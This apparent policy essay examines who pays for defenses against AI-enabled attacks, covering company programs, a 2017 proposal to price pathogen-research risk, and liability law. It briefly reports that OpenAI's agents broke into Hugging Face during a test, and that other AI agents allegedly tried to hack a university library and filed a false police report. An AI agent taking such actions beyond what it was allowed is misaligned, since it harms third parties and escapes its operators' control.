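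This help covers only part of the problem. Ji and Lohn, the Georgetown researchers, argued in CyberScoop that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. They want governments to measure how exposed the country is, test how systems perform under attack and shorten recovery times. Agencies also collect and pass on warnings from companies and intelligence services, which requires competing firms to trust them.

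When Anthropic launched its October program, it wrote that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

### Why companies give less than they would all want

If Anthropic pays for a stronger incident-response network, its rivals OpenAI and Google also benefit from a calmer public mood and a lower risk of a harsh new law. Blomquist and colleagues described this free-riding problem for AI safety in general.

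Suppose that four developers depend on the same response network, and that each extra dollar spent on it saves each of them 40 cents and everyone else $3. A developer that gives a dollar alone gets back only 40 cents, so it keeps the dollar. If all four give 25 cents, each gets back 40 cents and is better off. Society as a whole gains $4.60 for every dollar, so the best level of spending for society is higher than the companies would choose even if they overcame their own free-riding.

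At the earlier cost of 30 cents per dollar of credits, a developer that gets back 40 cents for each dollar will give credits without any agreement, provided that they do as much good as the same amount of cash. If credits do half as much good, the developer gets back only 20 cents and needs another 10 cents, which could come from publicity or new customers.

This may help to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have answered each other's programs with new ones, when simple free-riding predicts that each company would wait for the others. OpenAI launched Daybreak about a month after Anthropic's Glasswing and followed it with Patch the Planet in June. Anthropic's $35 million fund came in August and OpenAI's $1 billion in September. Competition for customers and reputation has probably led both companies to give more help than they would have otherwise.

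It also pushes the help toward visible programs built on the company's own product. A utility that learns to defend itself with Daybreak is likely to become a paying customer when the subsidy ends. Paying a maintainer to remove duplicate reports may be more useful, but it brings little publicity. Some self-interest is harmless or even helpful. Anthropic noted that much of its own infrastructure depends on the open-source projects it scanned, which gives it a reason to keep paying after the publicity fades.

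OpenAI announced the $1 billion less than two months after its own model broke into Hugging Face during a test, which invited suspicion about the timing. The Straits Times reported the two together in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment can still be useful even if it was a response to criticism, because water utilities need the help. But it does not compensate Hugging Face, and nothing ties its size to the harm that OpenAI's tests or products cause.

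The OpenAI Foundation has less reason to favor visible products, and its staff have made the public-goods argument. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain that the foundation granted more than $125 million for scientific datasets because no single institution may have enough incentive or capacity to fund some of them. The same argument applies to a sensor network that detects unfamiliar pathogens. The foundation prioritizes biosecurity methods that work against any pathogen, but its $130 million for resilience must also cover three other areas. By comparison, it has given $100 million to Alzheimer's research.

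### Who gets the help, and for how long

When companies pay voluntarily, they also decide whom to protect. OpenAI's application process for maintainers and other defenders doesn't guarantee funding, access, or a timeline, according to The DropTimes. A government agency would also have to choose among applicants, but a town it rejected could appeal to its elected representatives.

Saini raises a related concern about commercial programs built around AI-discovered flaws. IBM and Red Hat described their Project Lightwell as a $5 billion commitment, but it is an investment in a service they sell by subscription. Chainguard, a security company, gives its paying customers repaired versions of widely used open-source software before the public release. The delay keeps patches away from attackers, but other users also have to wait for them.

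Red Hat has promised to submit its fixes to the original projects, which could make everyone safer. To show whether this works, Saini proposes measuring how long a fix takes to reach the public version after a customer gets it, and what share of findings lead to a public fix. No vendor published either figure.

A company can end a gift when its finances or priorities change. Access can also stop for reasons the company doesn't control, as it did when US export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's models. Public funding is not always steadier, as CISA's cuts show, but a legislature has to vote on a budget and defend it, while a company can quietly let a program shrink.

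Gifts might also weaken the case for public spending, because a finance ministry may decide that companies are already paying to address a problem. There is little evidence that this has happened. CISA's cuts began before the large company programs, so the programs did not cause them. The Python Software Foundation withdrew an application for a federal grant a few months before Anthropic promised it $1.5 million over two years in January (Willison, 2026). In the case of the British lab, the companies' offers came with £100 million of new government funding, though it is unknown what the government would have spent without the companies.

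### Making a promise binding

A contract is the simplest way to turn a pledge into an obligation. American courts differ on whether a charity can enforce a promise if the charity gave nothing in return. An agency or nonprofit could avoid that uncertainty by signing an agreement that specifies the help it will receive, the dates, and what the company owes if it falls short.

The contract should state the help in tokens of a named model or hours of an engineer's time, not only in dollars. The company sets its own list prices, so a dollar amount of credits doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of use. If Anthropic doubled the price of a model, a $35 million credit would buy half as much use of it, and the company would still have kept its promise. If prices fell, as they often do for older models, recipients would gain.

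An escrow account gives stronger protection. The company pays cash to an independent holder, which passes it to the defender when a specified event happens, such as the release of a model above a certain level of hacking ability or a rise in vulnerability reports beyond what maintainers can handle. The company could no longer change its mind, and with the right legal form the money could remain available if the company went bankrupt. Credits are a poor fit for escrow because they are worth nothing if the company stops running the model.

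*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting public money into a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund for disease monitoring, with multiyear funding, automatic emergency funding and matching grants for state and local governments. Developers could also pay into such a fund, and its managers rather than the donors would decide how to spend the money.

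A condition on release would apply directly to the decision that creates the risk. Glasswing's head start resembled such a condition, but Anthropic did not tie the release of Claude Fable 5 to the number of patches. A rule requiring patches for half the reported flaws would still have blocked the release in November, when 12% had patches. It would also have rewarded Anthropic for reporting fewer flaws, and competitors' models would have reached the public in the meantime.

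A commitment to pay before a release would work better than a commitment to wait. Anthropic could have promised that, before releasing a similar model, it would pay to assess and repair every flaw it had reported. On the earlier assumptions, that would have cost at most $14.2 million for the reports it had sent by November, less than half the face value of its August fund. Maintainers could have refused the money, but they could not have delayed the release.

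The commitments so far are looser than any of these. OpenAI treats its six-month deadline as a target and announced no penalty for missing it. The Cabinet Office published no contract terms for the lab, though the parties may have signed some. Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Python Software Foundation comes closest because it fixes both the amount of money and the period.

Developers could deal with free-riding by making their pledges depend on one another. In the example of the four companies, each could promise 25 cents toward every dollar of defense, on condition that the other three did the same. Nobody would risk paying alone, and a contract could bind all four. If one refused, the other three could still go ahead, since each would pay 33 cents and get back 40. The fourth would get its 40 cents without paying, so each company has a reason to be the one that stays out.

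## A 2017 proposal to price the risk of pathogen research

No developer could opt out of a compulsory charge, but somebody would have to decide how large it should be. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) addressed that problem for pathogen research. It proposed that a laboratory planning a dangerous experiment should count the expected harm to the public as part of the experiment's cost. Expected harm is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do.

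### The dispute over altered bird flu

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. H5N1 often kills the people it infects, but it does not spread reliably from person to person. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached a similar result by a different method. The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended against publishing either paper, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Supporters said the experiments would improve disease surveillance and vaccines. Opponents feared that an accident or a malicious reader could start a pandemic.

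Both papers came out in 2012, during a year-long voluntary pause by 39 flu researchers. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments of this kind and commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

Farquhar and colleagues built their proposal on the fact that the risk of a laboratory accident is easier to estimate than the benefits of the research. For an accident to cause a pandemic, a worker must catch the virus and infect people outside, and the outbreak must escape control. Accident records and models of disease spread give a rough probability for each step. Nobody can list the possible benefits in the same way, because scientists run experiments when they don't know what the results will be. When researchers rebuilt the 1918 flu virus,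 critics called the promised benefits vague, yet the researchers later argued that their work had helped manage the 2009 flu pandemic. The risk of misuse is harder to estimate than the risk of accidents, because attackers' aims and skills vary, but easier to estimate than the benefits, and insurers do sell cover against terrorism.

Scientists who review grant applications already compare projects with uncertain benefits. Under the proposal they would still do so, and only the cost they see would change. Suppose two projects each need $1 million and reviewers rate them equally, but one carries an expected public harm of $500,000. Reviewers now see the same cost for both. With the harm included, the riskier project would cost $1.5 million and lose unless its science were clearly better. Its laboratory could lower that total to $1.3 million by spending $100,000 on better containment, if that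 cut the expected harm by $300,000.

Charging laboratories would leave less money for science, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could raise research budgets to compensate. Taxpayers would then pay roughly what they pay now, but the money would pass through the funders who choose the experiments. At present, disaster agencies pay and have little control over the risk. For publicly funded research, the charge is meant mainly to influence which experiments are chosen.

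### Insurance or a central charge

The first way to set the price relies on insurers. The legislature makes laboratories liable for accidents even if nobody was careless, and specifies which losses count, perhaps damage to health but not lost tourism. It requires laboratories to buy insurance because a university could not pay for a pandemic, which makes it judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Insurers estimate the risk and quote a premium, which goes into the grant budget. A laboratory with safer equipment should get a lower quote. The laboratory still pays the first part of any loss, which limits moral hazard. The law also caps liability, as American law does for nuclear plants, because a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest insurers.

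The second way relies on the state. When officials identify a worrying area of research, they commission a body to estimate the risk without counting the benefits. The body converts expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, a figure economists derive from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Laboratories must pay the resulting charge to a central authority to do the work. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) wrote that the money would most naturally go to the agencies likely to absorb the cost of a catastrophe, such as those for public health and disaster management. To save paperwork, the assessors could set one price for a whole category of similar experiments.

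The choice between insurance and a central charge depends mainly on whether anyone could trace a disaster to its source, because insurance pays out only when somebody is liable. If a virus escapes from a laboratory, investigators have a reasonable chance of showing where it came from. If a terrorist group uses something it read in a published paper, the victims would face a long legal fight to show that the researchers were responsible. A central charge avoids this fight because the laboratory pays in advance according to the size of the risk. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider insurance best suited to work whose main danger is an accident. In the case they started from, however, Gryphon concluded that the risks of misuse looked at least as large as the risks of accidents, so insurance against accidents alone would leave out half of the danger or more.

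Insurance could cover some deliberate harm. In notes on compulsory laboratory insurance, Cotton-Barratt suggested making laboratories liable for the simple, direct consequences of their work, including the deliberate release of a virus they had made. That would cover harm from a virus stolen by an employee, but not from one that a stranger rebuilt using a journal article. The 2016 paper also mentioned market-share liability, in which firms that might have caused a harm split the damages according to their share of the market. It left open the choice between insurance and a central charge.

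### What the price would be

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) contains the kind of estimate that an assessor would need. American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at the second-highest level of containment in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. In published models, the chance that one such infection would spread worldwide ranged from 5% to 60%. These figures imply a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does the work. Flu pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the altered virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They concluded that the expected number of deaths per laboratory-year was between 2,000 and 1.4 million.

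They put the mildest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which appears to be a mistake. Infecting 24% of 7 billion people and killing 1% of those infected would cause about 17 million deaths. The larger number fits their conclusion, since 0.01% of 17 million is 1,700, or roughly 2,000.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, answered with an estimate for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided that by ten to allow for airtight cabinets, thorough training and a rule that people work with animals in pairs, then reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by 80% for antiviral drugs. This left about one infection in 10 million person-years. He divided the chance that an infection would spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by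 another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine the worker, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. For ten people with access, he expected an infection to spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby responded in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that the factor of ten was arbitrary and that vaccination and drugs would probably reduce infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, not 100. They also pointed out that many workers in the original accident data had been vaccinated, so Fouchier was counting that protection twice. Their strongest evidence came from three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In each, staff had moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe, so the laboratory's airtight cabinets could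 not protect the people who received it.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, thought Fouchier's rate of one infection per million laboratory-years was too low, but used it to show that the research would be too dangerous even if the rate were right. He assumed that an infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people, which gives 14 expected deaths a year for each laboratory.

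The table converts these estimates into prices at $10 million per life, a round number close to the one US regulators used at the time. Fouchier thought the assumed death tolls were unrealistic but offered no alternative, so his rows use Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of a pandemic, per laboratory | Deaths in the pandemic | Expected deaths per year | Yearly price |
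|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 billion | 1.4 million | $14 trillion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | 17 million | About 2,000 | $20 billion |
| Klotz, using Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 10 million | 140 million | 14 | $140 million |
| Fouchier, high | 1 in 33 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.04 | $420,000 |
| Fouchier, low | 1 in 400 billion | 17 million | 0.00004 | About $400 |

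The highest price is more than 30 billion times the lowest. For a laboratory that spends $1 million a year, Fouchier's figures imply a charge somewhere between negligible and heavy. Klotz's charge would end the research, and so would any higher one. On Klotz's assumptions about spread and deaths, the charge would fall to $1 million only if infections reached the public less than once in 140 million laboratory-years. No accident record could show that a laboratory was that safe, so an assessor would have to rely on arguments about how well the safeguards work, which is what the virologists and epidemiologists disagreed about.

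Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the pessimistic ones dominate the average. An assessor who was 99% sure Fouchier was right, and gave a 1% chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, would arrive at $200 million a year. The price therefore depends almost entirely on the probability the assessor gives the pessimistic estimates.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that the estimates are highly uncertain, but argue that an explicit number is better than an implicit one because people can see it and dispute it, and because it limits the errors people usually make when thinking about small probabilities. This is a good argument for publishing estimates, and the exchange between Fouchier and his critics supports it, because each factor he used was open to challenge. It is a weaker argument for charging somebody based on those estimates. A funder could use them to choose the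 safer of two experiments without settling the absolute level of risk, but setting a charge requires knowing that level.

Because of the cap, insurance premiums would be far lower than central charges based on the same estimates. Suppose the law capped liability at $10 billion, in line with Cotton-Barratt's suggestion of a limit "perhaps in the billions of dollars". On Klotz's figures, the insurer would face a 1 in 10 million chance of paying $10 billion, so the premium would be about $1,000 a year before the insurer's own costs, compared with a central charge of $140 million. On the lower estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, the premium would be $1 million instead of $20 billion. Farquhar and colleagues expect a large enough cap to make laboratories more careful even though it leaves out the worst losses. That is plausible if the risk is near the top of the table. If the risk is as low as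 Klotz calculates, a premium of $1,000 a year would change nobody's behavior, and regulators would have to control the risk by other means.

### The Pirbright leak

An earlier accident illustrates the kind of risk that Farquhar and colleagues proposed to price. In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease. The strain matched one kept at the nearby Pirbright site, which housed the Institute for Animal Health and a vaccine factory owned by Merial. Two official reviews concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from the site's drainage pipes into the soil, and that vehicles had carried it toward the farm.

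The disease reached only eight premises, but the response affected the whole country. Movement bans caused hardship for sheep farmers in Scotland and Wales, hundreds of miles from the leak. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), the official review of the government's handling of the outbreak, reported costs of £47 million to the agriculture department and £100 million to the livestock industry, not counting losses elsewhere in the economy.

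Farquhar and colleagues say these costs fell on governments, farmers and consumers because nobody could show that a specific party had been negligent. That is broadly right about the criminal law. Surrey County Council considered prosecuting over a breach of the site's license but could not prove which laboratory was responsible, according to Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak*.

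Fourteen farmers sued in the civil courts, with more mixed results. The judge, Tugendhat (2009), recorded in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* that the institute and Merial paid the full claims of the seven farmers whose animals had been culled, without admitting liability. Each defendant thought that any liability belonged to one of the others. Tugendhat had already dismissed the claims of the other seven, whose animals had not been culled, holding that there was no duty to protect them from purely economic losses. Mondaq (2009), a legal news service, called this limit reassuring for liability insurers.

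The Pirbright accident had a known site of origin, which makes it the easiest kind of case for insurance. Even so, requiring insurance would not have made the laboratories pay for most of the damage unless the law also made everyone on the site jointly liable and covered farmers' losses from the government's control measures. A legislature has to make those choices about who deserves compensation before an insurer can price them.

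A central charge would have avoided both issues, but its accuracy would have depended on the government knowing the state of the drains. The agriculture department licensed the site, yet Anderson was told that its senior managers were unaware of the weaknesses there. A model that the department commissioned in 2005 estimated that an average small outbreak would affect six premises and cost £20 million. The actual outbreak cost about seven times as much, although the two figures may not include the same losses. Foot-and-mouth is a well-studied disease, so a price for an altered flu virus could be even further off.

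In November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial's factory released the virus into the drains again. This time it went no further, because the government had refused to renew the factory's license until the drains were improved. A specific rule prevented a second outbreak without anyone having to estimate its probability.

### The authors' reservations, and what funders did

Farquhar and colleagues raise several problems with their own proposal, including that research may move to countries that don't charge for risk. They think many scientists would rather stay at leading laboratories, and they suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain kinds of work.

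Charges could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, because a laboratory that expects its premium to rise after one has a reason to hide the next, and others then can't learn from it. Under the proposal, assessors could ignore recent accidents, or the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums because of them. Either remedy would limit the use of accident records, which are among the few data available; Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, for example, started from four reported infections.

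The central charge is also vulnerable to pressure, because setting it takes a great deal of judgment and the people who would pay have every reason to press for a low figure. Unlike a public assessor, an insurer stands to lose its own money if it underestimates the risk. This difference matters less for the rarest disasters, because an insurer might collect premiums for decades before an accident revealed that its estimate was too low. A large enough accident could also bankrupt the insurer, so it may be judgment-proof too.

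No funder appears to have adopted either version. The US government ended its funding pause in December 2017, four months after the paper appeared, and introduced an oversight framework. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the framework sets criteria for deciding whether to fund experiments that make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Officials approve or reject each proposal and do not charge for the remaining risk. Critics of the framework did not ask for a charge either. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish its reviews in advance and have senior officials sign off on approvals. A yes-or-no decision is reasonable at the prices their own estimates imply, since a charge of $20 billion amounts to a refusal.

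### Applying the idea to an AI model

Misuse is the main worry when a company releases a capable AI model, and the reasoning of Farquhar and colleagues favors a central charge in that case. It may be impossible to show which model helped an attacker, or whether the attacker could have managed without it. Responsibility is also split when an AI-assisted experiment goes wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (October 2026) points out that the developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them has all the information. With a charge paid before release, no one has to work out who was responsible afterward, though the government would still have to choose which of the three to charge.

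The premise about benefits applies less well to AI. A developer can forecast what a model will earn, so it can compare a charge with the expected profit and decide without a panel of reviewers. Revenue leaves out the gains that users and defenders enjoy beyond what they pay. But a regulator would have much more information about benefits than Gryphon had, and could reasonably attempt the full comparison of risks and benefits that Farquhar and colleagues wanted to avoid. A charge on a private company would also shift costs to the company, in addition to changing decisions, since nobody would be raising a public research budget to compensate.

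Estimating the risk would probably be harder for AI than for pathogen research, because laboratories have accident records and there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. In the worked example at the start, a developer without the safeguard would owe a corrective charge of $100 million a year, the expected damage with a public defense in place. If expert estimates ranged from 100 times lower to 100 times higher, the charge could be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion. That range is much narrower than the range of the flu estimates, but it still includes both trivial charges and charges that would ruin all but the largest companies.

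The assessor doesn't need the exact figure to change the developer's conduct, however. The $40 million safeguard halves the risk and therefore the charge, so a developer that owed only the charge would buy it whenever the full charge was above $80 million. If the correct charge was $100 million and the assessor set it at $300 million, the developer would still buy the safeguard, although it would overpay and might cancel a worthwhile model. If the assessor set it at $50 million, the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard. The assessor therefore needs an estimate on the correct side of the threshold, and needs to know how much each precaution reduces the risk.

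The timing of the charge would depend on how the company releases the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw access, so a yearly charge that falls as the safeguards improve makes sense. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy indefinitely. Lipsitch and Inglesby made the same point about publishing the recipe for a virus, where the risk is that someone will misuse it now or at any time in the future. A charge on published weights would have to cover all future years at once, even though the model's dangers may shrink as newer models overtake it or grow as people find new uses for it.

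The reporting problem also applies to AI developers. If Anthropic's August disclosure about the gap in its biological filters had raised the charge on its next model, the company would have had a reason to describe the lapse less fully. The fix that Farquhar and colleagues propose, ignoring recent accidents, would discard some of the best evidence about how well a developer's safeguards work. A better rule might raise the charge only for lapses that outsiders discover first.

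Some AI incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, look more like Pirbright than like bioterrorism. Nobody has to estimate the odds of such incidents beforehand if a rule makes the developer pay afterward.

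## Liability for AI-enabled attacks

A charge on risk makes a developer pay before anything has happened, while tort law makes it pay afterward, and only for losses that somebody can prove. Tort law is the part of civil law that covers harm outside a contract. Proof is difficult when a criminal did the damage. In much of the United States, the agencies that responded to the attack would still have to cover their own costs even if the victims won in full.

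### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a criminal uses a company's model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital for a week. To win a negligence suit against the company, the hospital must prove that the company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the shutdown, and that the law compensates the kind of loss it suffered.

American courts don't usually require people to protect strangers from criminals, but they expect people not to create unreasonable risks. A hospital suing an AI company over an AI-enabled attack would argue that the company created such a risk by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. The company would reply that it sells a general tool and owes no more to the victims of its customers than a telephone company does.

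Breach depends on what a careful developer would have done. Courts rely heavily on industry standards and practice, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), and a developer's own practices would probably count too once a subpoena revealed them. NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, but developers have promised to work toward shared standards of that kind, so failing to draw up a plan for severe risks might be a breach.

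Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects breach to be extremely difficult to prove. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he explains that the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that under current law, not building or releasing a model doesn't count as one. If the company used every safeguard known at the time and the criminal still got through, the hospital would lose its case.

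The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts generally reject this excuse when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant careless, and a developer that publishes reports on how criminals might misuse its models can hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. It is harder to show that the model made a difference. Suppose 100 criminals each try to do $1 million of damage, and 60 would succeed without the model but 90 succeed with it. The model caused only one in three of the successful attacks, so no single victim can show that it was more likely than not the cause, and the developer pays nothing for $30 million of extra harm.

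The usual rule can also make the developer pay too much. If only 20 criminals would have succeeded without the model, the model probably caused each of the 90 attacks, so the developer would owe $90 million for $70 million of extra harm. A court could avoid both errors by making the developer pay a fraction of every loss, as in the market-share liability that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mentioned, but the court would need a good estimate of what criminals could have done without the model.

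Courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, as the English court did with the Pirbright farmers whose animals had not been culled. Cyberattacks cause many losses of this kind. A hospital whose machines stopped working has a better claim than a supplier that lost a week's orders.

### Lawsuits so far

Victims of a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and their families are suing OpenAI in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the number of claims at 37. The province sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations as dangerous and that its leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

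The province's allegation is about what OpenAI knew, so the province doesn't have to prove that the model taught the shooter anything. But the province and the victims still have to show that a company owes strangers a duty to report its customers. OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

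The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations are important evidence. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province, but CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered their release in early December. A developer can keep such records when it runs a model on its own servers, but it has none to hand over if a criminal downloads the model and runs it at home.

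The Hugging Face attack is easier to trace, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over it on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Hugging Face didn't bring the case, so a victory might not compensate it.

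In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents it attributes to AI agents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want a court order restricting the developers' conduct, not damages, so winning would not pay for anyone's losses.

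Settlements have also left the law undeveloped. Character.AI and Google agreed in January to settle a suit over a teenager's death, as NTI noted. Surnow considers it unsettled whether model providers are liable for what others do with their models, and points out that Anthropic faced no repercussions after attackers used Claude in a spying campaign in 2025. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's own warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

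### Why governments usually can't recover their costs

In March 1981, four railroad tank cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona. The city evacuated people from as far as a mile away and spent $41,954.81 on overtime, equipment, medical staff and food. It sued the railroad and lost. The Ninth Circuit's *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Ry. Co.* (1983) established the free public services doctrine, under which taxpayers bear the cost of emergency services, even when someone's negligence made them necessary, unless a statute provides otherwise.

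The judges reasoned that taxes already spread the cost fairly, and that companies and their insurers don't expect to be billed for it. They acknowledged Coase's idea of placing a cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, but doubted that a court should settle a question of public finance when the legislature could change the rule. They would have reached the same result if the railroad had been strictly liable, so making AI developers strictly liable would not by itself let agencies recover their costs.

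Courts have applied the doctrine to fires, gas leaks and plane crashes (Lawrence 2013, *Trying to Recover Public Costs Incurred in Dealing with Man-Made Disasters*). They have also applied it to crimes. A California court refused to let a county recover police costs from the organizers of an illegal protest at a nuclear plant, and a Georgia court refused to let a county recover the $2 million it spent identifying and burying bodies that a fraudulent crematory had left on its land.

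Gun cases are closer to AI misuse because the defendant sells a product that criminals use. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in 2004 when it rejected Chicago's suit against gun makers. But in 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court had let Cincinnati sue gun makers for similar costs because the harm was continuous, unlike a single derailment. Lawrence was therefore wrong to write that every court to consider the doctrine had accepted it. Under the Ohio court's reasoning, a city might recover the cost of a steady stream of AI-enabled attacks but not the cost of one catastrophe.

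Governments can also recover what they spend to protect their own property. The Wyoming Supreme Court's *The State of Wyoming v. Black Hills Power, Inc* (2015) concerned a wildfire that a power line had allegedly started. The state spent about $5.2 million fighting the fire and owned about 9,900 of the 61,000 acres that burned. The court adopted the free public services doctrine but let the state seek the cost of protecting its own land. Based on acreage, that cost would be about $840,000, though the court left the amount for trial.

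The same distinction would apply to a cyberattack. A city whose own network came under attack could sue for the cost of saving it, like any other victim. A public response team that spent a week restoring a private hospital's network probably could not sue for its costs. Philadelphia police would probably have no claim for time spent on a false report unless a statute gave them one.

If British Columbia claims the cost of its police and emergency services in its suit, and California law applies, OpenAI can cite the protest case. A provincial statute lets British Columbia recover the cost of treating people whom a wrongdoer injures, but the province would have to persuade the court to apply that statute in California.

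### What oil and toxic waste laws do differently

Congress has changed the rule for some kinds of accident. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a state or city can recover the net cost of "increased or additional public services," including fire and health protection, after an oil spill. A 1980 toxic waste law makes those responsible for a release of hazardous substances pay governments' cleanup costs. Wyoming makes railroads pay for fighting the fires they start. A few states have also passed laws to recover some costs of climate change from fossil fuel companies.

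Under both federal laws, a company can escape liability if an outsider was the sole cause of the harm, but it must show that it took due care and guarded against what such outsiders could foreseeably do. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not avoid liability by blaming a criminal unless it had taken precautions against foreseeable misuse. The developer would have to prove that it had, whereas in the hospital's negligence suit the burden of proof is on the victim.

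Under the Oil Pollution Act, a company also loses this defense if it fails to report a spill as the law requires. A similar rule would help with the reporting problem in Farquhar and colleagues' proposal, because a developer would have less reason to hide an incident if doing so meant losing its best defense.

The laws limit what companies owe. For most waste sites, the company pays all the response costs plus up to $50 million in damages, but the limit doesn't apply if the company broke safety rules and that was the main cause. In the worked example, $2 billion of emergency work held an attack's damage to $50 billion. Under the same formula, a developer would owe $2.05 billion. Ordinary tort law would make it liable for the $50 billion but not the $2 billion.

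If ordinary liability for an attack would already bankrupt a developer that can lose at most $20 billion, adding response costs would do little to change its conduct. Governments would also compete with the victims for whatever it had left. Recovering response costs matters more for smaller attacks, where the developer can pay.

### What the new AI laws cover

Three states have laws aimed at severe risks from frontier models. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None makes a developer compensate victims or repay an agency for responding to an attack.

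Attorneys general enforce these laws through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. A developer that broke the rules before an attack that did $1 billion of damage could face a $3 million penalty for a repeat violation, or 0.3% of the damage. These laws impose no penalty on a developer that followed the rules, however much harm its model did.

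The New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private suits to enforce them, while California's does not, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The bars leave ordinary negligence claims in place. The laws may help victims, because if a company broke its own published safety plan, a victim's lawyers can use that to argue that it breached its duty of care.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over harm. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors use them, if the developers disclose enough about how the products work. Neither bill is designed to repay agencies for responding to attacks,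 and both will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. Once a victim proves that a defect contributed to the harm, a criminal's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Courts will still have to decide whether a model that criminals can trick is defective.

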